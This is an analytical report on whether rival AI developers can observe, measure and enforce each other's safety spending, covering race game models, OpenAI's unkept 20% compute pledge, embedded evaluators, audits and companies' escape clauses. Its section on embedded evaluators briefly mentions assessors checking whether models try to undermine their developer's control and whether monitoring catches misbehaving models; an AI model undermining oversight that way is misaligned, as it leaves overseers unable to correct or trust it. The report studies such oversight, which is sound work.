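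The developers would then have to judge each other by progress again, which produces false alarms. Information about progress and information about safety spending work best together, because a rival that reports a large safety budget and still advances unusually fast deserves a closer look. The AI Futures Project's proposed rule that companies publish their safety research would also make relabelling less tempting.

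A lab can still waste safety money without intending to cheat. Spending money on safety is easier than finding research that works, and a lab under outside pressure may care more about the size of its budget than about the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that in voluntary commitments, AI labs define what safety means, assess whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. A rival that sees only total spending would have to rely on the lab's own account of what the money bought.

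Spending of doubtful value can still show that a developer is willing to make sacrifices. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage in AI, describes costly signals as one way to make a commitment credible. In the two-developer example, spending 2 while the rival spends 0.5 costs a developer 1.125 per period compared with racing. A pretender might bear that cost for one period to win the rival's cooperation, then gain 2.25 by cheating for one period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 2.03, so one period of spending is weak evidence that a developer will keep cooperating. Two periods would cost 2.14 for a gain worth only 1.82, so a pretender would not bother. A developer that wanted lasting cooperation would still find two periods well worth the cost.

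### Models in which rivals observe the safety budget

No model published since 2025 appears to let a developer observe how a rival divides its resources between safety and speed, and then respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms see only whether a rival has stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, countries cannot cheat on safety research alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fixes the rate at which players learn about safety. It sketches a version in which each player chooses how much to invest, with diminishing returns, but leaves the full analysis to companion work.

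The closest evidence comes from the race games of Fernández Domingos and Han and of *Humans Are More Diverse*. In these games, a player's choice between safe and unsafe development also determines its speed, so they cannot separate the effect of seeing a rival's safety choices from the effect of seeing its progress. An experimenter could separate the two by making progress at each step partly random and showing some players only their rival's choices and others only its position.

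Other models include a firm that sees another's safety investment before choosing its own, but the two are supplier and customer. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the developer of a general AI model invests first, and specialists who adapt it invest afterwards. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the provider invests in safety partly because its customers face safety-related costs and will pay more for a safer AI model. A competitor instead wants to see a rival's safety investment to learn whether it can be careful without falling behind.

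*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests what such a model might find. Its labs do not choose their safety spending, but Gan calculates the effect of a rule that makes them all devote a higher share of compute to safety, which is roughly what perfect observation and enforcement would achieve. When racing labs devote 5% of compute to safety, they put 50% into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When the safety share rises to 25%, they take compute from their customers and raise capability research to 75%, so the risk falls only to 53.6%. If the labs also agreed on a common research share, the risk would fall to 4.1%. In this model, developers that could see and enforce only each other's safety budgets would race faster than before.

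## Whether faster detection helps when developers distrust each other

In the models so far in which developers respond to one another, faster detection has either helped or made no difference, because it shortens the time in which a developer can profit from cheating. But quick news of a rival's restraint can also give a developer a reason to delay its own. A developer that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops can risk racing until then. The earlier two-developer example left out this strategy. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* analyzes it and finds that its consequences depend on how much the developers trust each other.

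Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is developing, both face a risk of disaster that depends on the leader's capability, and a disaster ends all profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

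### Where the race ends if everything is visible

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops developing. A firm that continues raises its future profits by some percentage per unit of capability but risks losing all of them. It gains most if its rival stands still, because each step then improves its relative position. At some capability level, the risk outweighs the gain even in this best case. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither firm goes past this level in any equilibrium.

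If one firm stops at the ceiling, the other sees that its rival really has stopped, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the danger by stopping. Continuing would earn it less than stopping, even against a rival that had stopped. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn.

The ceiling may still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of capability with a constant market share, plus another 0.5 if it is taking customers from an equally capable rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8, the firm's total gain, at a capability of about 3.5. The chance that disaster has struck by then is 78%.

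Both firms would do better to stop much earlier, when the hazard reaches 0.3 at a capability of about 1.0, because neither takes customers from the other when they advance together. The chance of disaster would then be 22%. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the leader goes at least as far as it would against a rival stuck at its starting capability. Here that point is a capability of about 1.9, and the chance of disaster by then is 44%.

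### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose that when a firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. News arrives at rate w, so the average delay is 1/w. The news is always accurate, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh use the profit formula from their pacing model, in which a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The hazard is a constant λ, larger than α, so two firms that could see each other would stop immediately. In the main example the discount rate r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. As before, the table gives a firm's payoff divided by its current profit.

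| What happens | Payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| The firm stops and its rival stops on hearing of it | (1 + w/r)/(w + r + λ + β) | Depends on w |
| The rival has stopped and the firm stops on hearing of it | (1 + w/r)/(w + r + λ − α) | Depends on w |

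Each payoff is a firm's earnings divided by its effective discount rate. A firm that stops alone no longer grows, loses customers at rate β, and still faces the hazard λ, so its effective discount rate is r + λ + β. If news can reach the rival, this phase also ends at rate w, and the firm then collects the safe payoff 1/r. This adds w/r to the numerator and w to the denominator. In the last row, the firm is the one still advancing, so its profit grows at rate α in the meantime.

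Stopping first is better than racing forever if

(1 + w/r)/(w + r + λ + β) > 1/(r + λ − α + β).

Multiplying out leaves w(λ − α + β)/r > α, or

w > rα/(λ − α + β).

In the example, the threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If news arrives more slowly than this, one equilibrium is for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain, and another is for both to stop at the outset. If news arrives faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

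A detection rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 units of time. Disaster arrives after one unit on average, so the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of learning of the stop before disaster strikes. The firm would still stop, because stopping together is worth 10 and racing only 1.18. If the unit were a year, an average lag of up to 15 years would be tolerable. In this example, two firms that trusted each other would need almost no monitoring.

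The firms might still hesitate to stop, because each would rather stop second. At w = 10, the firm that stops first gets 8.90, while one that learns of its rival's stop and follows gets 9.53. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other gives in. At w = 100 the advantage of stopping second falls from 0.63 to 0.07, but each moment of joint racing lowers the firms' payoffs as much as before. They therefore stop sooner, and their expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w. By the paper's formula, it is at most 0.18 at w = 100 and 0.015 at w = 1,000.

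### Doubt about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that would never stop, which they describe as crazy or irrational. But a rational firm that estimated the hazard to be below α would also keep developing even after its rival had stopped, so an honest disagreement about the danger could lead to the same behavior.

The paper expresses trust as odds, the probability that the rival is willing to stop divided by the probability that it is not. Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%.

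Two willing firms can end the race in two ways. In one, a firm stops first and relies on its rival to follow when the news arrives. If the rival turns out to be unwilling, the firm gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. If the rival is willing, the firm gains the difference between stopping first and racing forever. Stopping first is worthwhile if the odds are at least

0.44/(payoff from stopping first − 1.18).

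The other way is for both to stop at an agreed moment without waiting for news. A firm that expects its rival to do so could instead race on and stop only on proof. If the rival is unwilling, this saves the same 0.44. If the rival has in fact stopped, it costs the firm the difference between 10 and the payoff in the last row of the table. Stopping together can therefore hold if the odds are at least

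0.44/(10 − payoff from waiting for proof).

These two conditions divide trust into three zones. At w = 0.5, the boundaries are at probabilities of about 9% and 17%. Below 9%, the firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both are willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because neither firm will stop first. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm facing a rival that seemed set to race forever would rather stop first.

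Even then, two willing firms may fail to stop. The longer a firm hears nothing, the less it believes its rival is willing, and it may no longer risk stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the chance of two willing firms racing forever is at most the square of the ratio between the boundary odds and the actual odds. At w = 0.5, this bound is 40% if trust is 25%, and about 4% if trust is 50%.

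### How quicker news can hurt

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also means that firms lose less by waiting for proof, which makes it harder for them to stop together. At odds of 0.09, stopping together fails once w passes about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only from about 1.79. Between these values, the firms race forever in every equilibrium, although they could have stopped if detection had been slower.

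The table shows the expected payoffs at these odds. The columns for stopping together and waiting for proof assume that a willing rival stops now, and the column for stopping first assumes that it races until it learns that the other developer has stopped.

| Detection rate w | Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | What firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
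| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Stop together or race forever |
| 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Only race forever |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One stops and the other follows |

The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because stopping first is barely better than racing and each firm would much rather be the follower. If the firms have not settled who stops first, the paper's bound still allows a 90% chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever, and a 30% chance even with instant detection.

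When firms can detect each other's actions almost instantly, even slight distrust makes it impossible for them to stop at the same time. Each firm could wait a moment, see whether its rival had stopped, and lose almost nothing. Firms that trust each other can still stop, but one of them has to go first.

This matters more when the dangerous range of trust is wide, and in the example it is narrow. By the paper's formulas, faster detection can remove the firms' only way of stopping if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above 12%, as detection speeds up, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails. Between about 5% and 7%, stopping together never works, so faster detection can only help. Below 5%, no amount of transparency gets the firms to stop.

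These percentages are low because the example's race is so deadly that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth taking a risk for. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the range in which faster detection can backfire moves to between 34% and 42%, and at least 13% trust is needed even with instant detection. Nobody has measured such a probability for AI companies. The copying in the race experiments is weak evidence because it came from strangers playing for £2. The statements that company heads made at Davos are also weak evidence, because a firm that never meant to stop would still have reason to favour a joint pause in public, since its profits would rise if its rival stopped.

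Faster detection also harms only the joint stop, which was never assured. At w = 0.3 the firms could stop together, but they could equally race forever, and they have no basis in the model for expecting one over the other. A regulator who kept detection slow to protect the joint stop would therefore be relying on the firms to coordinate on it.

Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same detection rate, but their formulas suggest that one firm could get round the problem by opening itself to inspection. A firm is more willing to stop first if its rival would learn of the stop quickly, and more tempted to wait if it would quickly learn of its rival's stop. Opening itself to inspection could therefore make a firm readier to go first without giving it a new reason to wait. The rival would be more tempted to wait for proof, but this does no harm if the plan is for the rival to follow. Since a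 firm does better by following than by leading, though, each might prefer that the other open up.

### What changes if the assumptions do

The most important assumption is that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be too costly, but an AI company that kept its models and computing power could probably restart. In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, they explain that the ceiling would then no longer apply. The argument for the ceiling requires a firm that has stopped to stay stopped. Rivals' threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the ceiling, but they could also support a much earlier stop. In the example with the 78% chance of disaster, the firms might then be able to stop at 1.0, the point they would both prefer. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model develops the idea of restraint backed by such threats.

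Allowing firms to restart would also change the role of trust. A firm that stopped first and got no response could resume, so it would lose less than 0.44. But firms could rely less on news that a rival had stopped, because the rival might start again once its competitor had halted. The follower would have to keep watching, and a long detection lag would again be harmful.

Firms can do better by racing than by stopping together if disaster risk persists after development ends. If the hazard in the main example stayed at 1 forever, stopping together would be worth 0.91, less than the 1.18 from racing, so even firms that trusted each other completely would race. If a tenth of the hazard remained, stopping together would be worth 5 instead of 10, and a firm would stop first only at average lags up to 6.5, down from 15.

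Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk persists after development stops, a firm stops only if the growth of the hazard, divided by r + λ, exceeds the firm's proportional gain in profit. A severe but constant hazard therefore gives a firm no reason to stop, because it will bear the hazard whether or not it stops. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every capability level prolongs the race, since firms that expect to lose everything have less to protect. AI risk probably doesn't end when development does, since people can still misuse or steal a company's existing models after it stops training new ones.

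The model also assumes that the hazard depends only on the leader. If each active firm added to the hazard, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for its rival, and Fudenberg and Koh conjectured in July that this might encourage the rival to race for longer. The August version proves that there is still a ceiling in this case, but it is at the point where a firm racing alone would stop. In the example with the 78% chance, the ceiling would rise from about 3.5 to 5.2 if a lone racer faced half the hazard.

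The results about delay and trust are proved only for two firms. With more firms, the danger remains if even one is unwilling to stop. Suppose a firm needed an 8% chance that all its rivals would stop. With one rival, it would need to think that rival 8% likely to be willing. With four rivals whose attitudes were independent, it would need to think each one 53% likely to be willing. Frontier AI companies would therefore need considerably more trust than the two-firm case implies.

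News in the model is also never false. A willing firm would have no reason to fake a stop, because it would want to halt once its rival had. But an unwilling firm would benefit from faking one, since its rival would then stop competing. If an unwilling firm could fool the monitoring, a reported stop would be less reassuring, however fast the report arrived.

Finally, no firm chooses how much to spend on safety, and a stop is much easier to recognize than a change in a safety budget. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms do choose their safety spending, but only once.

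A developer that could raise its safety spending gradually would need much less trust to begin. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer would lose 1.125 by raising its spending from 0.5 to 2 if its rival did not respond, so it would have to think the rival at least 50% likely to match it. If it raised its spending only to 0.6, it would risk losing 0.005 and would have to think a match only about 3% likely. Small steps would let developers test each other while risking little, but a rival that could see only progress, not safety spending, would have little chance of noticing them.

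## Whether safety effort can be measured and checked

A developer can match a rival's safety spending, or punish a cut in it, only if both agree on how to measure it. The race models assume this agreement. In the two-developer example, safety spending is a number such as 0.5 or 2, and both developers know what it means. A real inspector would have to pick something to count, and a developer could inflate almost any count without making its systems safer.

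### What an inspector would count

Compute is the most natural measure of safety effort, because safety research and capability research compete for it and companies already track which teams use which chips. But the company decides which projects to label as safety work. An hour on an old chip also provides much less computation than an hour on a new one, so a company could meet a target in chip-hours by giving its safety team its worst chips.

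An inspector would also have to choose whether to measure safety effort as a share of computing capacity or as an amount. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4. If each gave 10% to safety, OpenAI would contribute about a third more than Anthropic. If each gave 0.19 gigawatts, that would be 10% of OpenAI's capacity and nearly 14% of Anthropic's. Under a matching pledge, the two companies would therefore have reason to argue for different measures.

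Counting staff is easier, but people move between projects, and researchers without chips can do little. OpenAI's Superalignment team, created in 2023 to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people, had about 25 members when it closed. According to its members, managers kept refusing the team's requests for chips, which an inspector who counted only staff would have missed.

Total safety spending would combine staff and compute, but a company sets the internal price of its own compute and could make its safety budget look larger by raising that price. Announced sums can also be hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. This is expected spending on a whole field of work, so a rival could not tell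 from it how much Anthropic spends on making its own models safer.

Published research is visible to everyone, but counting papers favors many small ones over a few important ones. The count also lags behind changes in effort, since papers a team began before a budget cut may keep appearing for months afterward.

An inspector could instead test the safeguards themselves, for example by checking whether a company's monitoring catches a misbehaving model. This is closer to what a rival cares about, because the rival benefits from safety and not from the money spent on it. But the evidence can be hard to judge. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing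 answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Whether a report passes inspection can therefore depend on whether the inspector assesses its conclusion or its argument.

Test results are also a poor measure of safety effort. A weak model may pass every test with hardly any safety work, so a developer could cut its safety research today and not see its test results worsen until its models became more capable.

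### Work that serves both purposes

Some research makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions does this, and debugging a training run can easily do so too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the interpretability company Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, will help with monitoring, debugging and alignment during training.

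Suppose developer 1 gives 6% of its compute to work that only improves safety and 4% to work that serves both purposes, while developer 2 gives 3% and 12%. Developer 1 is ahead by 6% to 3% if the inspector counts only pure safety work, but developer 2 is ahead by 15% to 10% if the inspector counts everything that helps safety. Each could honestly believe that it was doing more and that the other was breaking a matching pledge.

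It is probably better for a pledge to count only the safety work a developer would not otherwise do, though this leaves out a lot of useful work. Developers have a commercial reason to do research that also improves their products, and they would do much of it anyway. Pledges are needed for the work that slows a developer down. However, an inspector would have to judge what the developer would have done without the pledge, and cannot determine that from records of past spending.

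Companies also have no agreed definition of safety work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. Counting safety-adjacent projects could make a company's reported safety budget much larger. The AI Futures Project's publication rule, described earlier, partly avoids such disputes.

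### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known public pledge of a measurable amount of safety effort came in July 2023, when OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount. The team relied on a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

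OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. One source disagreed with the others about when the trouble began, but none thought the company had kept its promise.

The promise was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. The table shows three. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that OpenAI's compute doubled every year from its July 2023 level.

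| Reading of the promise | Share of July 2023 compute in years 1 to 4 | Share of each year's actual compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6% |
| 20% in total, mostly in the last year | 1%, 1%, 1%, 17% | 1%, 0.5%, 0.3%, 2.1% |

Under the last reading, a team with 1% of the company's compute in its first year would have been exactly on schedule. The promise referred to a fixed amount of compute, although it sounded like a fifth of OpenAI's total. Because OpenAI was growing quickly, even full compliance with the most generous reading would have left the team with a small and shrinking share of the company's resources by the fourth year.

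Outsiders could not check any of this because they did not know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or how much the team used, and they had no right to be told. The employees who did know had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's separation agreements let the company take back former employees' equity if they criticized it, though Altman said it had never enforced this and would change the terms.

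A rival that had increased its own safety spending in response to the promise would have waited ten months to learn that OpenAI was not keeping it, and by then the team no longer existed. The news also came from a journalist's sources, who might not reveal the next broken promise. No leading developer appears to have published what share of its compute, staff or budget went to safety in 2025 or 2026, so a rival today would know even less about such spending than OpenAI's rivals did.

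### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside organizations mostly tested finished models. These tests reveal capability and some dangerous behaviour, but little about how a company works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that much of the risk arises before release and often depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model. The company can also control what outsiders publish. For example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account.

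Evaluators embedded in a company can see some of its conduct. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams have, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

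METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published in November, had looser terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A rival could learn about Anthropic's speed from this finding, but not about its safety budget.

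OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November, has four outside assessors with narrower access:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Access to that run's checkpoints and monitoring records |
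| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These tests cover conduct and the models' behaviour, but not how much OpenAI spends on safety. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI grants and which it refuses.

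Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

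Two of the publishing rules would keep important information from a rival. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which leaves in place the delay that makes cheating worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. Under Apollo's terms, the assessors can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If Superalignment's members had told an embedded assessor about their missing compute, the assessor would have needed documents or OpenAI's confirmation to report it. The assessor could still have reported that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which is more than outsiders learned before May 2024.

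Embedded evaluators could check a company's safety spending if the company let them. Anthropic expects such evaluators to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, which could include a commitment about compute. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff, and an auditor could trace a budget in the same way. METR has not proposed doing this. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers alignment, control of AI agents and the acceleration of research, all of which bear more directly on danger than a budget does.

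The companies can also refuse outside evaluation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a British AI safety institute. Any company in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. A developer is most likely to refuse or withdraw when it has something to hide, although doing so would itself warn rivals.

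Evaluators may depend on the companies for money too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of compute, equipment and workspace.

### Audits and disclosure laws

More formal checks are planned. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An audit of internal controls would reveal conduct, but it would reveal safety spending only if the standards required companies to record it.

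California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 with similar requirements and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028. These laws also regulate conduct, and their main provisions don't require developers to disclose their safety budgets.

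SB 53 could still help enforce a promise like OpenAI's. It prohibits a large developer from making materially false statements about its compliance with its own framework, so a company that wrote a compute share into its framework would take a legal risk by misreporting it. The law also protects some whistleblowers, which might have made Kahn's sources less afraid to speak. But companies write their own frameworks and can revise them, so the law gives them no reason to include such a promise.

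A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need measurement standards and rules that make companies fix the problems they find. Without a standard, an auditor asked to certify a safety share of 20% would have to ask what the 20% referred to, the same question the Superalignment team faced.

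Developers also voluntarily publish information about capability. In a December 2026 post on how to measure capabilities, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge a developer's total compute, they cannot work out the share spent on safety, even when they know how much compute the safety teams use.

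### Checking compute between countries

Rival governments have less access to each other's companies, so most proposals for international agreements focus on chips, which are physical objects, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. An inspector would first compare production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres to see whether any were missing. Satellite images and electricity use could help find undeclared sites.

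The inspector would then check what the declared chips were doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data continuously, so measuring their power use or the traffic between them can help distinguish training from serving customers. The operator could also keep records of each training run, and the inspector could repeat a random sample of the steps on trusted machines to see whether the results matched. Staff interviews and reports from protected whistleblowers would provide evidence that does not depend on equipment.

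These methods are better suited to enforcing a ceiling on capability work than a minimum for safety work. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling need to show that no large training run exceeded it, and the physical signs of such a run are hard to hide at a declared site. Enforcing a minimum would require them to know what a computation was for. Repeating part of the computation would prove that the code ran as described, but not that its purpose was safety.

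A ceiling may also reduce risk more. In Gan's model of competing labs, a higher safety share removed most of the danger only when the labs also agreed on a common research share. The ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improved, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in model capabilities.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Monitoring that is thorough enough to show that a state is complying with an arms agreement may also reveal enough to rivals to threaten the state's security. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to such agreements, because often no level of monitoring can show compliance without threatening security. Their cases include the Cold War arms competition and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where information that could clear Iraq of hiding weapons could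 also help an enemy attack it.

The earlier two-developer example can show how this works. Let inspections catch a cheat with probability q in each period, and suppose that they also leak secrets, for instance to competitors outside the agreement, which costs each developer 2q per period. A developer earns 2 − 2q if both keep their pledges and 0.875 if they race, and cheating gains it 1.125 at once. With a discount factor of 0.9 and permanent racing after a breach, keeping the pledge is at least as good as cheating when

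q(1.125 − 2q) ≥ 0.125.

This holds when q is between about 15% and 41%. Less thorough inspections do not deter cheating, and more thorough ones leak so much that the agreement is no longer worth protecting. If the loss from the leak were 3q instead, no level of inspection would work. If it were only q, any q from 12.5% to 100% would work.

The replies to Coe and Vaynman mostly propose ways to reduce what an inspection leaks. One is to use an intermediary who sees everything but publishes only a verdict, as METR does to some extent at Anthropic. The British Parliament's business committee recently asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, and the company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but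 repeated the company's concern about helping competitors. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this was no reason to refuse confidential disclosure to the committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Cryptography may allow inspection without a trusted intermediary. Two parties can compute a result together without seeing each other's data, so a company could keep its model secret and an evaluator its test questions while both learned the score. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The computation took just over a minute, but it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a public dataset rather than a frontier model and a confidential test. In a later collaboration involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the participants published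 their method but no score.

The same technique could let a company prove that its safety share exceeded 20% without revealing its total compute or what the rest was for. But the proof would rely on the company's own records, so it would still succeed if the company had listed a capability project as safety work.

A third reply is that the leak need not be a reason to refuse if disclosure is mutual. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's theory, each side reveals its information only to a rival that has committed not to exploit it. Daley's argument, mentioned earlier, is less hopeful, because the security risk of admitting inspectors can make agreement harder even as monitoring improves. Safety spending may be easier to disclose first than capability, because a company gives away less by revealing how many chips its safety team uses than by revealing how it trains its models. The chip count is sensitive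 mainly when disclosed with the company's total, which a rival needs to calculate the safety team's share. Developers worried about revealing the total could pledge a fixed amount of compute instead of a share, and have an auditor confirm only that the safety team received it.

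## What conditional pledges AI companies and governments have made

In the race models, a conditional pledge depends on what a rival does. In AI policy, an "if-then commitment" usually means something else. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready. One of its examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The condition concerns only the developer's own model, so the promise holds whatever rivals do.

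A pledge can also depend on what rivals do. A reciprocal condition commits a developer to restraint if its rivals show restraint, while an escape clause lets it relax its safeguards if theirs are weaker. The pledge in the earlier two-developer example contains both, since the developer promises to spend 2 if its rival has signed and 0.5 if it has not.

### The companies' safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks of the kind Karnofsky describes. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The table sorts the main conditions in three companies' frameworks.

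| Framework | Condition on its own model | Reciprocal condition | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Stronger safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold (May 2025) | Recommends some measures for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone (February 2026) | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones (May 2025) |
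| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "high" capability | None | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Mitigations once a model reaches a critical capability level | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | The same sentence |

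Companies have acted on the conditions about their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

The escape clauses are more specific than the reciprocal conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the careless rival's. If every company followed this rule, all the others could lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful developer.

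An escape clause might deter a developer from relaxing its safeguards if it knew its rivals would then relax theirs. But Anthropic justified its 2025 clause by arguing that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the risk once a rival was already creating it. If this is true, such a clause protects a developer from falling behind but gives its rival little reason to be careful. In the two-developer example, a developer that pledges to spend 2 but spends 0.5 gets 3.125 until its rival also drops to 0.5, and 0.875 afterwards. If the rival's drop made no difference to safety, the developer would lose only its competitive advantage and would still get 2.375, more than the 2 it gets for keeping the pledge.

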